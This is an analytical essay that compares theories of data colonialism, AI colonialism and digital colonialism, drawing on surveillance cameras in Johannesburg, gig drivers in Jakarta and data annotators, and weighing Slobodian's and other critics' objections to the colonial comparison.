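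Critics object that the people who can pay for this surveillance are mostly white, while those who have no say in it are mostly Black. In 2015 half of South Africans lived in poverty, and 93 per cent of the poor were Black. Michael Kwet compares the cameras to the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry under apartheid. He traces the history of surveillance in the country from paper passes onward in *Surveillance in South Africa* (2020).

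The comparison with passbooks is only partly fair. Pass laws applied only to Black people and restricted where they could go, whereas the cameras film everyone and do not restrict movement. The comparison would be much stronger if guards stopped Black people far more often after an alert, but the Pulitzer Center article contains no figures on that. Vumacam's spokeswoman called such claims an attempt to mislead the public and denied that the system could carry out mass surveillance. Her denial is hard to reconcile with a colleague's remark that the company wanted enough coverage that vehicles could not "hide from the system".

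The company credited its cameras with 85 arrests in seven months in one business district, though it did not know how many led to convictions. South Africans have good reason to want protection, since police recorded 165,000 violent crimes in the last three months of 2021. Bhobo, in *South Africa’s “Big Brother” Spy Cameras Face Public Outcry over Privacy Concerns*, found residents divided over the cameras, with some firmly in favour.

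No foreign power is clearly in control in this case. The cameras came from China and Sweden and some of the software from Denmark, but South Africans founded the company and pay for its services. Hunter (2022), in *Ruth First Lecture 2022*, connects the related fibre business to a South African investment group. Coloniality describes the case better than neocolonialism because apartheid left behind the racial gap in wealth. It also created an opportunity for private security firms in the late 1970s, when the government moved the police from ordinary crime to suppressing unrest. The clearest foreign element is testing. A sales engineer for the Swedish supplier said that AI developed in Europe and America was often tried out in South Africa.

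Since then the state has become more involved with the network, as the activist Thami Nkosi feared. Johannesburg's roads agency had tried to block new cameras on privacy grounds but lost in court, according to Biometric Update's *A 2020 court fight in South Africa reveals dominance of biometric surveillance*. The judge did not rule on privacy. By the 2025/26 financial year the government of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, had access to 7,271 Vumacam cameras and had 960 of its own, according to ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026). In September 2026 it offered the cameras to police investigating the murders of nine women. *Vandals target Gauteng's CCTV camera network* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the province had spent 124 million rand on its own cameras and that vandals and thieves have put several of them out of action.

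Facial recognition may come next. Vumacam said in 2022 that it did not use the technology and would not consider it without adequate regulation. *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* (van Rooyen, 2026) uses tender documents to show that the national police now want it on their body cameras, although no law governs such use. The danger to civil liberties has therefore grown, but it is an elected South African government that has gained power.

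### Motorcycle taxis in Jakarta

Long before algorithms dispatched Jakarta's motorcycle taxis, or *ojeks*, drivers worked from street corners, haggled over fares and organised themselves by neighbourhood. Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes how the Indonesian company Gojek changed this with an app it launched a few months after Uber arrived in August 2014. Gojek attracted drivers with large bonuses, then cut the bonuses as it recruited more drivers and fought a price war with its Singaporean rival, Grab.

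Kejo, a Gojek driver who had left a stable job, earned 700,000 to 800,000 rupiah (roughly $48 to $56) a day until 2016. By 2022 he made at most 300,000 for an afternoon and early evening. Working 22 days a month at that rate would bring in 6.6 million rupiah, still above Jakarta's minimum wage of 4.6 million, though fuel and repairs presumably come out of it. Kejo considered himself lucky because the algorithm sent him plenty of orders. It penalised drivers for being inactive, even when they were ill. Gojek's parent company replied that most drivers worked part-time and valued the flexibility, and that it offered them health insurance and sick pay.

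Drivers found ways to resist. Some practised "account therapy", rejecting unwanted kinds of orders for days until the algorithm stopped sending them. Others installed unauthorised apps that faked their location, so that a resting driver appeared to be at work. The most popular had more than half a million downloads. Drivers also met at roadside "base camps", where they shared advice and organised. *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023) calls this "distributed solidarity" and traces it partly to older traditions of mutual aid. In 2018 one drivers' association threatened to strike during the Asian Games, and the transport ministry agreed to recognise motorcycle taxis, which had lacked legal status.

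Recognition did not give drivers the protections that employees have. Platforms treat drivers as "partners", which leaves them outside labour law, according to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Thousands of drivers went on strike in Jakarta on 29 August 2024, according to *Indonesia* (2025), published by the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC).

President Prabowo Subianto announced on 1 May 2026 that platforms could take no more than 8 per cent of a fare. The Straits Times' *GoTo, Grab to cut driver commissions to 8% in Indonesia* (2026) reported that both companies would cut their commissions from 20 per cent on 1 July. On a fare of 20,000 rupiah, a driver would keep 18,400 instead of 16,000, a rise of 15 per cent, but a new charge of 2,400 rupiah on the driver would cancel the gain. Kusnadi (2026), in *Gig platforms evade commission caps through hidden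 fees*, an opinion piece from later that month, accused platforms of getting round the cap in roughly this way.

In October the Indonesian government launched a presidential regulation on online motorcycle taxis (Antara News, *Indonesia launches regulation on online motorcycle taxi services*, 2026). It caps platform fees at 8 per cent and also covers partnership terms, delivery charges and driver protection (Metro TV, *Perpres Ojol Terbit, Biaya Platform Maksimal 8%*, 2026). A consumer group has warned that fares could rise (Wibowo, *Tarif Berpeluang Naik Usai Perpres Ojol Terbit*, 2026), so passengers may bear some of the cost. It is too early to know whether drivers will be better off once fares and the number of orders adjust.

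The Indonesian case is good evidence of exploitation by algorithm but rather poor evidence of colonialism. An Indonesian founded Gojek, and its drivers' complaints closely resemble those of Uber drivers in the United States, who have had less success in organising. Foreign investors helped pay for the price war, and the drivers had few alternatives, which made the terms easier to impose on them. But Indonesia's president could order a foreign and a domestic platform to give up more than half their commission, and both said they would comply, which is hard to reconcile with outside control of the economy.

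### What "decolonial AI" asks for

Proposals for decolonial AI range from improving laboratory practice to remaking the world economy. Mohamed and colleagues are near the practical end. They want developers to question their own assumptions while they build a system, not only in an assessment afterwards. They also call for "reverse tutelage", in which people at the periphery teach those at the centre. Their example is a tool that scored online comments for toxicity. Affected users exposed its failings, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. Finally, they propose supporting political communities that can contest or reverse the use of a system, including grassroots groups of AI researchers such as the Deep Learning Indaba in Africa.

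Mollema thinks reforms of this kind are too easy to co-opt. He cites Adams's earlier warning that industry and governments could adopt decolonial language without giving up any power, and he fears that "participation" could become another way for companies to look ethical. His alternative is "disenclosure", a term that the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe took from Jean-Luc Nancy. Colonisers enclosed the world by fencing off land and dividing people by race, so decolonisation means taking the barriers down. Applied to AI, disenclosure means removing the barriers that AI systems erect or reinforce:

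- Political disenclosure would dismantle racial and economic divisions, using policies that suit local conditions but belong to a worldwide effort.
- Ecological disenclosure would repair the environments that AI depends on, and would make AI sustainable before anyone promotes it as a benefit to the climate.
- Epistemic disenclosure would restore the standing of people whom AI systems misclassify or whose knowledge they discount.

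These are goals more than instructions. Mollema leaves putting them into practice to future work and concedes that nobody knows what the world economy would look like afterwards. The word "barrier" is also ambiguous. The last part of Hao's series is about a Māori couple who want to keep control of their community's language data, which means putting up a barrier against outside companies. Mollema could answer that he opposes only oppressive barriers, but the idea of disenclosure is little help in deciding which ones are oppressive.

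## How the two concepts differ and where they overlap

A community that keeps recordings of its language away from outside companies may be resisting both data colonialism, because the recordings come from its members' lives, and AI colonialism, because the companies want to train models on them. The choice of term hardly matters in that case, but it matters a good deal in others because the two concepts locate the harm in different places and imply different remedies.

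### Each concept placed inside the other

Mollema states the difference most exactly. He says AI colonialism "conceptually overlaps with data colonialism" because data extraction serves AI. But he calls the two "inequivalent", since people who use the term AI colonialism want to stress colonial injustices that arise from developing or deploying AI systems. Such injustices include taking data and underpaying the people who label it.

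Mollema's description of the two concepts as overlapping is more accurate than the one in his introduction, which classes the extraction of both data and natural resources as AI colonialism. For data, that would be right only if all extraction served AI, and much of it does not. For example, a company can sell people's addresses to a debt collector without using an AI model.

Couldry and Mejias instead treat data colonialism as the broader concept. In their 2021 survey of the field, they contrast algorithmic coloniality, which Mohamed and colleagues target, with "the wider transformation of data colonialism". They also regard racial inequalities in AI as inherent in the data practices that their theory describes. By 2026, they were calling data colonialism the most accurate way to describe the relations that AI corporations maintain over human life, and their case included the land and natural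 resources that AI infrastructure consumes.

The water that cools a data centre does not meet Couldry and Mejias's own criterion for data colonialism. In the 2021 survey they explain that they prefer "data" to "digital" because a new colonialism emerges when companies convert aspects of people's lives into data for profit, and digitising something is not enough. The water is not an aspect of anybody's life converted into data. Couldry and Mejias could answer that it belongs to the same system because the data centre exists to process such data, but by that reasoning the steel in the building's roof belongs too, and the word "data" no longer distinguishes much.

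The disagreement is partly about where to start. Research on data colonialism would start with data extraction and treat AI as a use for the data, while research on AI colonialism would start with AI and treat data extraction as a source of supply. Each could cover the other's subject. Researchers on both sides would still agree that extracting data and building AI are different activities, and that stopping one would not necessarily help the people affected by the other.

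### Where the words came from

The vocabulary is older than today's AI industry. Couldry and Mejias trace it to a 2010 conference paper in which Lilly Irani, Paul Dourish and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", a way of examining how history and unequal power shape the design of computer systems. In 2013 the philosopher Roberto Casati published a book against "digital colonialism", by which he meant the belief that any activity that can go digital should. A school in any country that replaced its paper books with tablets would be an example. In their 2026 literature review, *Colonialismo digital*, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo observe that Casati's use of the term had only a metaphorical link with colonial history.

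Activists helped connect the term with former colonies. In July 2017 Global Voices, an international network of writers and digital rights advocates, published a study of Facebook's Free Basics, and The Guardian ran a story on the programme with "digital colonialism" in the headline. Nothias argues that such campaigning, together with older precedents for the critique, helps explain why scholars in several disciplines developed related theories at the same time. The dates mostly fit his argument, since Couldry and Mejias's article followed in 2018 and Michael Kwet's on digital colonialism in 2019. But Thatcher and colleagues had already published in 2016, and they took their theory from Harvey.

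Nothias thinks the history of Free Basics is relevant today. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, he describes technology companies aggressively rolling out "free" generative AI tools and warns that people should "never conflate free of charge and free". The phrase "AI colonialism" became familiar later than the other two, partly through a 2022 series in MIT Technology Review.

Among academics, data colonialism has been the more influential idea. Slobodian reports in The Ideas Letter that Couldry and Mejias's 2018 article has more than 2,000 citations and Kwet's more than 1,000. The literature on digital colonialism is nevertheless large enough to be confusing. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo found 51 academic texts that discuss it in depth, all from 2015 or later, and 36 of them had lead authors at institutions in the richer countries. They identify three uses of the term:

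- a metaphor that likens taking data to taking land or labour;
- a name for a new colonial order, with new places and new actors;
- a claim that digital technology continues historical colonial domination.

They would keep "digital colonialism" for the claim about continuity, rename the metaphor "data extractivism" and call the supposed new order "digital coloniality". The last suggestion seems unhelpful because Quijano uses "coloniality" for what survives from the old order, while this theory's main claim is that something new has begun.

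Others avoid the dispute by dropping the word "colonialism". The researcher Neema Iyer uses "digital extractivism", which, according to Stanford HAI's *Digital Extractivism in Africa Mirrors Colonial Practices*, has nine types, including cheap digital labour, data extraction, mining, infrastructure monopolies and tax avoidance. The list is useful to investigators because they can check each item without first deciding what colonialism was. But it leaves out domination, and a country can sell its minerals cheaply without being dominated.

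### Kwet on who owns the technology

Kwet's theory starts from the ownership of technology. His 2019 article, as García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo quote it, defines digital colonialism as a structural form of domination exercised through centralised ownership and control of software, hardware and network connectivity. Two years later, in *Digital colonialism*, he described it as the use of digital technology for the "political, economic and social domination" of another nation or territory.

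He compares today's cloud data centres and undersea cables with the ports and railways of colonial economies. The comparison works best for infrastructure that people cannot avoid. If a foreign company's railway was a farmer's only route to market, he had to pay whatever the company charged, even if he owned his land and his crop. The company didn't need to take anything from him by force or know anything about his private life.

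Kwet's main case is South African schools. When he wrote, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its software. Poor children often get their first proper computer from a school or a donor, who also decides which programs it runs. Kwet expects some of them to grow up preferring those programs, and future developers to build on them. This could happen even if Microsoft collected no data about the children. The case also becomes one of data colonialism because Microsoft proposed that the education department collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood for anyone who kept an account.

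Couldry and Mejias object that Kwet's theory can be redescribed as global surveillance capitalism in a neocolonial setting. This objection is fair to the part of the theory that concerns data, but charging a school for a software licence involves no surveillance. Couldry and Mejias also complain that Kwet says little about Chinese companies in Africa. Kwet replies by citing the economist Sean Starrs, who found that among the world's largest listed companies, American firms earned 76 per cent of profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms 10 per cent. These figures predate ChatGPT, and worldwide shares are weak evidence about any one country. Kwet notes that Chinese companies hold large foreign markets in surveillance cameras and 5G networks, so a city with Chinese cameras on a Chinese network might reasonably worry more about Beijing.

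Kwet's concept, like the other two, includes nearly everything. His essay covers data as a raw material for AI, annotators in China and Africa, and cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Usage is also unsettled. Roberts and Montoya (2023), in *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, say that digital and data colonialism "may be considered one and the same", then report that some people treat data colonialism as a subset of digital colonialism, because the latter also includes hardware and internet connections. Nothias's definition, quoted in the Spanish review, is broader still, covering profits, data, labour, natural resources, dependence on products, violence and the imposition of cultural values. It is an excellent overview of the subject, but it cannot be used to distinguish one harm from another.

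The table compares the three concepts by what is most distinctive in each, leaving out what its holders add at the edges.

| | Data colonialism | AI colonialism | Digital colonialism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main source | Couldry and Mejias | Mollema | Kwet |
| What is taken | Records of daily life | Labour, minerals, energy and data, as well as a group's control over its own affairs | Fees, data and cheap labour, along with control of a country's technology |
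| Who is subjected | Potentially anyone, with the worst effects in former colonies | Mainly formerly colonised peoples, and marginalised groups in rich countries | Countries of the Global South |
| Where the harm arises | In recording people's lives and using the records for profit | In developing and deploying AI systems | In the ownership of software, hardware and networks |
| Who dominates | American and Chinese data companies | AI developers, and the companies and states that use their systems | American technology companies, with the support of their government |
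| What remedy follows | Refusing extractive products and returning data to the people it came from | Removing political, ecological and epistemic barriers | Free software, shared knowledge and technology under local control |

The theories differ most on who is subjected. A woman in Shenzhen whose movements Tencent records is subjected to data colonialism, but Kwet's theory doesn't cover her because it concerns the domination of another nation. Mollema's theory would cover her only if she belonged to a marginalised group and the records were used in an AI system that wronged her.

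### Two questions and four cases

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether somebody takes data from people's lives for profit, which points to data colonialism, and whether the harm arises in building or running AI, which points to AI colonialism. Neither answer proves that a case is colonial, because that also depends on who dominates whom.

It is harder to tell whether AI is the source of a harm, because almost every large company now uses some AI. If a clerk with a spreadsheet doing the same work would cause about as much harm, AI is not the source of it.

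When a fitness app sells a London runner's heart rate and sleep records, that is data colonialism alone, if it is colonial at all. The company takes data from her life, but AI is not essential to the harm, because a clerk could send the file to an insurer, and the insurer could charge everybody who sleeps badly an extra £100. If the insurer instead used a model to infer an illness from thousands of small signals that no clerk could combine, AI would be essential to the harm, and the case would no longer be data colonialism alone.

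The case of a data annotator in Nairobi is nearly the reverse. Suppose she labels violent posts so that a model can learn to recognise them. Somebody may have taken the posts from other people's lives, but she supplies labour for a wage. If her pay is too low or the material makes her ill, the harm arises in building AI. Couldry and Mejias could point out that her employer probably logs her speed and keystrokes, which they would recognise as a data relation. But ending the tracking would not raise her pay or cure her illness.

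Her case also shows a weakness in the AI question. A content moderator at the next desk may read the same posts to remove them from a social network. The two do almost the same work, with the same risks, but only the annotator helps build AI. For this kind of labour, AI colonialism looks like part of an older business of outsourcing unpleasant digital work, and Kwet treats it that way.

The case of Jakarta's motorcycle taxi drivers fits both concepts, because the algorithm that assigns their work relies on records of what they do. A clerk could punish one driver for taking a day off, but could hardly punish a whole city's drivers within seconds, as the algorithm can. Taking the data and running the system are parts of the same harm, because the records make this control possible. Mollema could cite the case as an example, and so could Couldry and Mejias. They would all be right about how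 the control works, though not necessarily about whether it is colonialism.

A country might rent a foreign model for its tax office and hospitals after supplying almost none of the data used to build it. Data colonialism then applies barely or not at all, and whether AI colonialism applies depends on the harm. If the model misreads the local language and people are denied treatment as a result, the harm comes from running AI. If the supplier might double the price or cut off the service, the country has a problem it would also have with rented payroll software. Kwet's concept describes that dependence better than either of the others. AI could make the dependence worse, since a model may do much more of a government's work than a payroll program does, but it would still result from the supplier's ownership of the technology.

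### Scraped text, synthetic data and chatbots

Text that developers copy from the web only partly fits the concept of data colonialism. A forum post about a miscarriage records part of someone's life, but a novel is a work its author chose to publish, and nobody had to track her to get it. Couldry and Mejias reject the comparison of data with oil, which exists before anyone extracts it, but the text of the web also existed before developers collected it. Their comparison with the seizure of land therefore fits scraped text better than it fits heart rates, though their account of how daily life becomes data fits scraped text less well.

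Scraping text to train AI models is primarily a matter for AI colonialism, and concerns data colonialism only to the extent that the text records people's lives. Search engines had been copying the web for decades, and most writers welcomed it because the search engines sent them readers. A model trained on the same pages can answer a reader's question without sending them to the original, or produce text that competes with it. The copying is much the same, so any new harm must come from what developers build with the copies. Whether the scraping is colonial also depends on whose text it is, since a bestselling author in New York, for example, is unlikely to be a colonial subject.

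Synthetic data, which a program generates for training other programs, widens the difference between the two concepts. Suppose a developer trains a new model on text, nine tenths of which an older model wrote. The older model learned from human writing, so the earlier taking still contributes to the result, much as slavery still contributes to the output of a mill bought with its profits, even after abolition. But the developer has taken less from people this time. If the developer replaced human writing entirely with such text, or with exercises that a computer can set and mark, new extraction for training could fall close to zero.

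Data colonialism would then describe how the model was made more than how it runs. AI colonialism would be almost unaffected, because the chips would still need minerals, the data centre would still need electricity, a government could still use the model to treat people unjustly, and a country renting the model would still depend on its provider. One kind of harm can shrink while the other stays the same, which is good evidence that the concepts are distinct.

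The two concepts overlap in chatbots. People tell them about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and a company may use those conversations to train its next model. Because the AI system itself collects data from daily life, stopping either the data collection or the AI development would mean changing the other. If chatbots take over more of what people now do through apps and search engines, the overlap will grow.

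The distinction between AI colonialism and data colonialism therefore holds in the hard cases, but only as a way to classify harms. It does not classify companies or datasets, because one company can at the same time harm its users by collecting data, its contractors by the way it builds AI, and its customers through the software it owns.

### A papal encyclical as a test

The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a good test of the distinction because the Pope had no stake in the academic argument. It describes the appropriation of data as colonialism (paragraph 178) but treats data work and mining as servitude (paragraph 173).

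This division is close to the one the two questions produce. Paragraph 178 is about taking data, whether or not it is used for AI. Paragraph 173 is about people whose labour helps build the technology, even if no one takes their data. But the Pope uses "colonialism" only for the data, as the theory of data colonialism would predict, and uses a different word for much of what writers on AI colonialism describe. Couldry and Mejias write that he chose "colonialism" to describe the power of the AI industry, which makes his usage sound broader than it is.

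However, the Pope departs from their theory on who is subjected. His concern about health data is for vulnerable regions rather than users everywhere, which puts him closer to Mollema and Kwet.

The labour arguably deserves a separate word. Servitude is a relation between a worker and whoever controls the work, while colonialism is a relation between peoples, so a miner whose boss comes from the next town may be in servitude without being colonised. But colonial governments relied heavily on forced labour, and Muldoon and Wu would say that separating the worker from the colony hides why certain peoples do the worst jobs. The encyclical's wording cannot settle this, since a pope chooses words to move consciences as well as to classify. It does show that a careful reader of the same facts can condemn both practices and call only one of them colonial.

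### What each diagnosis asks people to do

If the harm lies in taking data, the obvious remedy is to stop taking it or give it back. Couldry, Mejias and their colleague Juan Ortiz Freuler helped create the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the states that sided with neither bloc in the Cold War. It calls on people to boycott extractive products and use alternatives, and on governments to stop buying from the big technology companies or accepting their free offers. It also calls for taxes and sanctions to pay for the damage, and for data to be returned to the people who generated it. Couldry and Mejias are wary of leaving this to governments. They warn that nationalist forms of technological sovereignty can be as much of a threat as data colonialism, citing Russia and Iran.

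Indigenous data sovereignty gives the power to communities instead. Roberts and Montoya want developers to follow the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An Indigenous interest group drew these up because the usual standards for sharing research data cover only how easy data is to find, access, combine and reuse. A community's health records could meet those standards even if nobody had asked the community's permission.

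Addressing AI colonialism requires action at each stage of making and using a system. Some of the measures are familiar, such as better terms for data workers, limits on pollution, and a say for the people it will be used to judge. Mollema quotes the scholar Kate Crawford's view that calls for labour, climate and data justice are most powerful when united. Uniting them may be good politics, but the remedies are still separate. A law that gave every Kenyan ownership of her personal data would not raise the annotator's wages. Slobodian, who doubts the language of empire, notes in The Ideas Letter that organised technology workers prefer to talk about walkouts and strikes, which are better suited to the problems of the annotator and the Jakarta drivers.

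As a remedy for digital colonialism, Kwet recommends free software, which anyone may use, study, modify and share. Many countries in the Global South embraced it in the early 2000s, though he concedes that many of those efforts have since faded. When Peru's government tried to move away from Microsoft's products, the company fought the change. The move to the cloud then weakened free software further, because the right to modify a program is of little use when the program runs on somebody else's computers. The same problem limits open-weight models, which help a country stop depending on its supplier only if it has somewhere to run them.

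Paying people for their data may do little to reduce a country's dependence on a foreign AI supplier. Suppose a country pays $40 million a year to rent a foreign model, and its people wrote 0.1 per cent of the text used to train it. If the developer paid $1 billion a year to everyone whose text it had used, in proportion to the amount of text, the country would receive $1 million a year. It would still owe the other $39 million to a supplier it could not replace.

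Remedies can also conflict. An open-weight model that understood a small community's language would be good by Kwet's standards, because any school could download it and no foreign company could withdraw it. But if the developer had trained it on the community's recordings without permission, releasing it would put those recordings permanently beyond the community's control.

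## Objections to the colonial comparison, and the replies

Boycotts, data-ownership laws and free software would make sense without the word "colonialism", so critics can fairly ask what the word adds. Some think it misdescribes ordinary capitalism. Others object that treating everyone with a phone as colonized trivializes real colonialism.

### Capitalism or colonialism

The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in The Ideas Letter that capitalism is a better description than colonialism. He grants that companies once conquered territory under royal charters, but governments took over their conquests, and most scholars regard company rule as a thing of the past. Technology companies remind him more of the transnational corporations of the Cold War, when poorer countries already had to worry that a new policy would drive investors away or provoke a proxy military intervention. States have since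 become better at blocking digital services and coercing the companies that provide them. He thinks that calling the power the companies do have "empire" does no harm but adds little to the analysis. He calls such talk "a rhetoric of shock", though he accepts that it may help to mobilise people.

Couldry and Mejias answered him on 1 December 2026. They agree that capitalism remains the world's dominant way of organising production. They say their argument concerns the colonial continuities that led to capitalism's present stage, and they do not think the present is "a cheap copy of the past".

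They base their case on their two principles, seizing vast assets and justifying the seizure, and a company could do both without governing anybody. OpenAI, for example, could have seized assets even though it has no provinces or governors. They also call the difference between colonialism and empire crucial, and connect empire with political structures. This distinction somewhat weakens Slobodian's essay, because many of the books he criticises have "empire" in their titles.

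The two principles are too broad. Suppose an investment firm buys water companies in thirty countries, raises the price of water, pays the proceeds to its rich shareholders and sincerely believes that it is bringing efficiency. The firm satisfies both principles, but "capitalism" already describes everything it did, so Slobodian's question about what "colonialism" adds remains unanswered.

One possible reply is that companies have colonised before, as Couldry and Mejias show in *Colonialismo de datos* (2026), an extract from their book. In the late nineteenth century the British South Africa Company, led by Cecil Rhodes, put up telegraph cables in the land of the northern Ndebele, now part of Zimbabwe. Advisers to the Ndebele king, Lobengula, suspected that the white men meant to tie him up with the wire. The wire was not used that way, but their suspicion of the company was justified. It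 declared war in 1893, partly on the pretext that local people were stealing the copper, and the telegraph helped it to coordinate its troops. By 1930 European immigrants, 5 per cent of the population, held about half the land.

The example of Rhodes's company shows that states are not the only colonisers. But the company had a royal charter and an armed force, so it resembled a government in the ways that mattered to the Ndebele. Its example is weak evidence about companies that have neither.

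Couldry and Mejias have also argued that money is an incomplete explanation. Writing in 2025 about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, they said that "surveillance capitalism" could no longer explain what was happening, because the aim was not merely to profit from tracking people. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their own theory, which is about taking data for profit.

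The word "colonialism" would be more useful if colonial history explained something that the search for profit doesn't. In a line that Slobodian quotes, Couldry and Mejias expect the footprint of data colonialism to lie over "the 500-year-old map of historical colonialism", and researchers can check whether it does. Suppose a Paris company sends its data labelling to Madagascar instead of Mozambique, where wages are about as low, because Malagasy workers speak French. The search for profit explains why the company wants cheap labour, but it finds French speakers in Madagascar because France ruled the country until 1960.

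Enough examples like this would support the claim of a colonial legacy, but not the claim that colonialism has entered a new stage. For the second claim, Couldry and Mejias point to the scale of the taking, from the work of artists and writers to the land under data centres, but scale alone cannot distinguish colonialism from a very large business.

### Subjects who do not know they are ruled

Slobodian contrasts direct colonial rule, which the people living under it could hardly fail to notice, with the harvesting of personal data, which is largely invisible to the people it affects until somebody else points it out. He thinks defending the analogy would require invoking internalised oppression, the contested idea that people absorb the outlook that keeps them down. Defenders of the comparison answer that the subjection sometimes becomes visible, for example when a driver loses a ride or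 an applicant fails an interview that an AI tool scored.

The objection is weak as a point about definitions, because none of the definitions from Butt, Go or Osterhammel requires the subjects to notice that they are being colonized. Nkrumah devised "neocolonialism" to describe control that is hidden because the country has its own flag and parliament. Lobengula's advisers could see the cables without knowing what the company would do with them.

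The objection that most Gmail users don't complain of being colonised is better as a point about evidence. A whole population's complaints of foreign rule are good evidence of it. Without such complaints, anyone who says Gmail users are colonised has to prove the harm by other means. This problem hardly arises for a worker who spends her day labelling violent posts or a family living next to a data centre's gas generators. Slobodian himself calls harms like the generators more tangible.

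### The comprador

Empires usually delegated, Slobodian writes, and sought the largest return for the smallest outlay. Much of the work fell to compradors, local middlemen who found the goods the colonisers wanted, and to local rulers who governed on the colonisers' behalf. Couldry and Mejias discuss go-betweens, but mainly as translators who cooperated for fear of something worse. Slobodian thinks this badly underrates their role, because colonialism worked by recruiting local people throughout its history.

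He is right about the history, but his point strengthens the colonial comparison more than it weakens it, because the AI industry has many middlemen. Suppose a foreign developer pays a labelling firm in a former colony $10 per hour of work. The firm pays the worker $2, spends $5 on rent, equipment and managers, and keeps $3. Its owner, whose grandparents may have been colonial subjects, makes more from the hour than the worker does. A critic who sees only foreign colonisers and local victims would overlook the owner.

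However, "comprador" can also be used to explain away evidence against the colonial comparison, with a local firm's failure taken as proof of exploitation and its success as proof that its owner is a comprador. It seems fairer to ask how much freedom the middleman has. By that test, the word fits well for a labelling firm whose only customer is a foreign company that sets the price and can leave at short notice, but not for Gojek, which competed with Uber and Grab in its home market.

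### What the colonised got in return

Slobodian also objects to the word "extraction". He argues that colonialism was an exchange, however unequal. Colonisers offered goods that local people wanted because they were scarce or technologically advanced, and took away spices, beaver pelts, copper and enslaved people. Silver from the mines of Potosí, in Bolivia, mattered less because of what it brought to Spain than because China wanted it and had little interest in most other European goods.

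This history supports Couldry and Mejias's argument in one respect. If real colonies involved trade, a company cannot refute the charge of colonialism merely by showing that its users get free email. But the objection does count against describing a "data grab" in which users get nothing in return.

Slobodian's list also shows why it matters who took part in the exchange. A ruler who sold captives for guns got something in return, but the captives did not. Similarly, a health ministry might hand over its patients' records for a discount on software, and the country's accounts would show a fair trade even if the patients gained nothing.

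Slobodian also says the literature on data colonialism often ignores pleasure. He describes a phone as a "box of delights", a phrase he borrows from the sociologists Kieran Healy and Marion Fourcade. Couldry and Mejias write of a "myth of convenience", and Slobodian replies that the pleasures are not only myths, because streaming a film is enjoyable and shopping online saves a tedious trip. He asks what critics should do if people don't want to be liberated.

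His own examples suggest a reply he does not make. The sugar, tea and coffee of the colonial trade went to workers in England and France. A Londoner who enjoys using a chatbot is in much the same position as an English mill worker who took sugar in his tea, and in a very different one from the person who cut the cane. The pleasure people take in technology is therefore a good reason to doubt that users in rich countries are colonised, but it has little bearing on whether miners or data workers are.

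Share ownership also counts against the comparison. More than half of Americans, Slobodian writes, have money in the big technology companies, either directly or through pensions and funds. An American teacher with $60,000 in a retirement fund, a third of it in technology shares, would gain $2,000 if those shares rose by 10 per cent. That is probably far more than anybody would pay for her data. She has almost no say in how the companies behave, and Slobodian concedes that special classes of shares keep control with the founders, but it is odd to call her a colonial subject when she shares in the companies' gains.

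He suggests that such people are "digital creoles", and he describes creoles as settlers who intermarried with Indigenous people. In Spanish America the word usually meant people of European descent born in the colonies, which suits his argument better. These creoles had real grievances against Madrid, and some led the wars of independence, but they also ranked above the Indigenous and enslaved people whose labour supported them. The teacher can likewise have a just complaint about tracking while benefiting from the work of people elsewhere who are paid less.

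This part of Slobodian's argument holds up. It is a strong objection to the claim that anyone with a phone may be colonised, but it has little bearing on the claim that AI exploits people in former colonies.

### Dispossession without violence

In 2019, the media scholars Segura and Waisbord objected that data companies' methods are not colonial because they do not involve brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" is an adequate term for what the companies do. Couldry and Mejias, who discuss this objection in their 2021 survey, reply that legal and scientific methods often replaced physical force as colonial relations developed. For them, the core of colonialism is a way of seeing the world's resources that entitles a few people to claim them.

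Monika Halkort, a media scholar then in Beirut, gives a good example of how official records can dispossess people. Halkort (2019), in *On the Coloniality of Data Relations*, writes about Palestine, where the Ottoman government had never made a comprehensive land survey before colonial explorers arrived in the mid-nineteenth century. She calls the census, the land register and the maps a first wave of datafication. Suppose a village has always grazed its sheep on a hillside that belongs to nobody in particular. The register must list an owner for every plot, so a merchant in town registers the hillside in his own name and sells it some years later. The buyer has a deed, but the villagers' customary right to graze there was never recorded because the register had no place for it. Halkort says that turning shared rights into exclusive titles in this way prepared for the transfer of land to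 Zionist settlers, long before the state of Israel existed.

She attributes the change to market competition rather than force. That seems only partly right, because a deed has value only if a court, and ultimately the police, will enforce it. Still, her case shows that a record can be an instrument of colonisation even without open violence. But the villagers, unlike the London runner, lost what the record described.

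Couldry and Mejias go too far when they write that the absence of physical violence today "merely confirms the multiplicity of means" of dispossession. If both violence and its absence would support the comparison, then violence is not evidence either way. Peaceful taking is consistent with both colonialism and commerce.

Segura and Waisbord's other objection is factual. They doubted that companies could turn life into data in Latin America as they had in Europe and North America, because the region's information infrastructure had been less developed for half a century. Couldry and Mejias call the point important but reply that China became intensely datafied in less time than that. They add that American companies are building the missing connections themselves and have offered their machine-learning expertise to redesign Latin American welfare systems through the Horus project. These are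 good reasons to expect the gap to close, but they don't show that it has closed.

### Casilli's warning

In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, Casilli (2017) asked whether an economy that moves data and value from the Global South to the North counts as neocolonial. He concluded that parallels with slavery, imperialism and colonisation miss what is historically new about today's inequalities. He preferred the term "coloniality" because it can describe exclusion and exploitation in both Western and non-Western countries.

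His account of digital labour explains the preference. He cites a 2010 estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, earned a median of $1.38 an hour, far below the American minimum wage. Somebody who picks out pictures to prove to Google that she is human does similar work for nothing. Because the paid worker may live in Ohio and the unpaid one in Lagos, a theory in which the North simply exploits the South would be hard to apply to either of them.

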